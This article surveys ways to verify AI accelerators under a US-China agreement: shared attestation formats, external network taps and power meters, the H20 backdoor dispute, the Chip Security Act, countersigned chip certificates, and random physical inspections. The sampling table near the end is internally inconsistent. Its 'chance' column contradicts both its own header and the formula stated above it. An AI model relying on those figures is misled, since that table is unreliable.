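These proposals describe what a chip should be able to prove. None is confirmed to specify SPDM or a Trusted Computing Group format, or to discuss Ascend chips by name. They implicitly assume that each side's chips could send reports the other side could read.

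Western policy institutes have produced much of this research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, cites work from the Center for a New American Security and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. No comparable Chinese proposal has been confirmed, so official statements are the best evidence of Chinese views.

### The case for a common format now

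A common format would cost little compared with the rest of an international verification system, because it would mostly require software and documentation. Inspectors could then use one verifier for every chip. Otherwise they might need decoding software from each manufacturer. A US inspector who had to run Huawei's software to read Huawei's reports would have reason to distrust the software as well as the reports.

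The time needed to develop secure chips is also an argument for starting early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that developing more secure chips would take at least two years, including testing and establishing mutual trust that nobody has added a backdoor, a hidden way to control or spy on the chip. A political opening might not last that long. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led to fairly quick international cooperation, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could do the same. Negotiators would then have to work with whatever engineers had already built.

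The engineers who write common formats at the IETF and the Open Compute Project come closest to putting this view into practice, although they do it for cloud customers. A similar argument appears in US export policy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place within about a year. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry out the checks, and Avellar and Grunewald say the same methods could help monitor later international agreements.

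No plan for a joint US-Chinese format is confirmed. Cloud customers and treaty inspectors want to know different things, so a format designed for the cloud might need major additions before governments could use it.

### Checks that need no trusted chip

Other researchers would put the effort elsewhere, because a common format does not make chips trustworthy. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips will be robust. The experts they interviewed said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

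Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also note that commercial incentives work against better security, since extra protection can slow a chip or delay its release.

They therefore suggest several ways to monitor accelerators from outside:

- **Network taps** record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Analysts then check whether the traffic fits the work that the owner has declared.
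- **Power meters and other sensors** help estimate how much computing has taken place. If the declared work should need 4 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the meters record 6, the owner has a third of the total to explain.
- **Trusted computers** run random parts of the declared work again to see whether they get roughly the same results.

Some of these devices could be fitted to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a device placed beside the accelerator to prove its location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. More recently, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has built on the network approach and aims to check the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

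External devices can also raise trust problems. An American network tap in a Chinese data centre could be used to steal the models it was meant to monitor. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use the same simple, open design, which each has examined. The country under inspection could scan every device, take apart a random sample and limit what the devices transmit. The inspecting country could supply and run the computers for the analysis in a guarded room, while the other country controlled everything that left the room.

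Two governments could examine a simple network tap much more thoroughly than an accelerator with billions of transistors and a design kept secret for commercial reasons. The tap would still need to sign its records in a format both sides could read, but they could agree on that format when they agreed on the device. It would then matter much less whether an Ascend supported SPDM.

Some checks need no new devices. Governments could protect whistleblowers, interview data-centre staff or use their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but the success of both would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

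This is a strong argument against treating a common format as the main task, but a weaker one for abandoning attestation. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, because outside devices give only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. They expect both approaches to remain open to circumvention until much more research and testing is done.

### American objections to cooperation

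Some US critics would rather not work with Chinese companies on shared standards at all. The House Select Committee on the CCP complained about Huawei mainly over control of the internet, but critics can make a more specific argument about attestation.

Engineers who help draft an attestation protocol see early versions and learn which attacks worry their colleagues. An engineer who noticed a flaw could tell their own government instead of the working group, and that government could use the flaw to disguise chips from foreign inspectors. A common format could also help Huawei sell accelerators in other countries by making them easier to manage alongside Western equipment.

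The risk is real, but excluding Chinese engineers would reduce it only slightly. They could still study the published specification and the open-source code, and would have less reason to report any flaws they found. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a format that made Ascend chips easier for inspectors to read would probably make them easier for customers to use.

### The H20 dispute

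Chinese officials instead object that self-reporting chips could become a tool of foreign surveillance. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

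In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors (Fortune, 2025). The lawmakers' calls and the experts' opinions are weak evidence that the H20 itself contained a backdoor.

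Attestation is also different from tracking. An SPDM report goes to the host that requests it, contains no standard location measurement and does not let anyone switch the chip off. An owner who does not want a foreign government to see the report can refuse to forward it.

But a location check can use the same signing key. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The signature shows which chip replied. If someone copied the key to a device near the server, the check would place the chip near the server wherever it really was.

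The US government could trust Nvidia to protect that key. A Chinese owner would have to trust that Nvidia's firmware does nothing beyond answering the challenge, which a valid signature from Nvidia could not prove.

### The chip-location bills

The lawmakers' demands that worried China's regulator are now close to becoming law. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead (FDD Action, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass.

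According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to help detect illegally diverted chips. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed options including on-site audits, certifications by US-based companies and timed location checks. Commerce could therefore choose a method that required no report from the chip.

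In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account supports the Chinese regulator's claim that the technology is feasible, but not its suspicion that the H20 already contained it.

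In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Beijing denounced the US measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. His was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the ban and the location rules both became law, the location rules would probably matter most for chips in other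 countries that smugglers might divert to China.

Nvidia has already begun to require something similar of cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. On November 30, it announced that they would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove their chips' identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

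Fleet Intelligence sends information about chips in other countries to the US government. It is a declared requirement, unlike a secret backdoor, but Chinese officials could still reasonably expect an international attestation scheme to send the US government the same kind of information. They would have more reason to accept a scheme that gave China equivalent evidence about chips in the United States and let each country control who received its reports.

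### Two signatures or a neutral one

Countersigning would prevent either country from certifying chips alone. Inspectors from both countries could watch a factory create each accelerator's key. Each country could then issue its own certificate for that key, which SPDM already allows. Verifiers would accept only chips with both certificates, so Huawei could no longer fake an accelerator by certifying a key stored on a server.

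The inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had copied the chip's secret during manufacture, and their signatures would not prove that the chip measured its firmware correctly. The two countries could also countersign each approved firmware build, but either could then delay the other's security updates by refusing to sign, so they would need a deadline for reviews or an emergency procedure.

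Baker and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for chips that can refuse to run forbidden work, which is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. In another variant, chips would need periodic licences to keep working. The country that owned the chips would issue the licences and the other country would only observe, so neither could shut down its rival's chips.

A neutral certificate authority, perhaps run by an international organisation, would avoid the need for two certificates. But it would add little assurance if it certified whatever keys Huawei and Nvidia submitted, since verifiers would still be relying on the companies. To add more, the authority would need its own staff in the factories, and both governments would have to let them in.

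The authority could also keep a chip register like the one in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If reports under one accelerator's identity came from Shanghai and Shenzhen at the same moment, the authority would know that someone had copied a key or relayed a report. It could not detect a copied key this way if reports signed with the copy replaced the original chip's reports, because there would be no duplicates.

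### Published firmware and inspections

A rival government would have good reason to ask for the source code of a chip's firmware. Its engineers could read the code, compile it themselves and check that the result had the same hash as the approved firmware. The check works only if the company also provides the exact tools and settings it used, because small differences in either can change the hash.

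Publishing the code would make it harder to hide a function in approved firmware, but would not prove that the chip ran that code. Baker and colleagues want developers to produce open, thoroughly examined designs that leading chipmakers could adopt for the security parts of their AI chips. Huawei and Nvidia could keep the rest of their designs secret, but each would have to give up some control over a part that affects the whole chip.

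Physical inspection could test whether real chips match their documents. Inspectors would not need to examine every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips in a large cluster has been altered and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Share of chips altered | Chance that an inspection spots an alteration | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
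|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | About 300 |
| 1% | 50% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 100% | About 3,000 |

Taking apart 300 accelerators worth $30,000 each would destroy $9 million of equipment, a modest sum for a large AI cluster. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and give little warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for listing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. The inspected country could protect its secrets by having its officials accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

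Inspections would also have to continue after installation. Physical attacks have defeated attestation on some deployed hardware, so a determined operator could make a sound chip unreliable. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras and tamper-evident enclosures, which inspectors could check at random.

Sampling works best for detecting alterations to only some of the chips. If the manufacturer had put a backdoor in the design, every chip would contain it and they would all look the same. Inspectors would have to compare a chip's physical layout with a design the manufacturer had disclosed, then find any hidden function in that design. Baker and colleagues list even the first step, comparing a scanned layout with its design, as an unsolved research problem.
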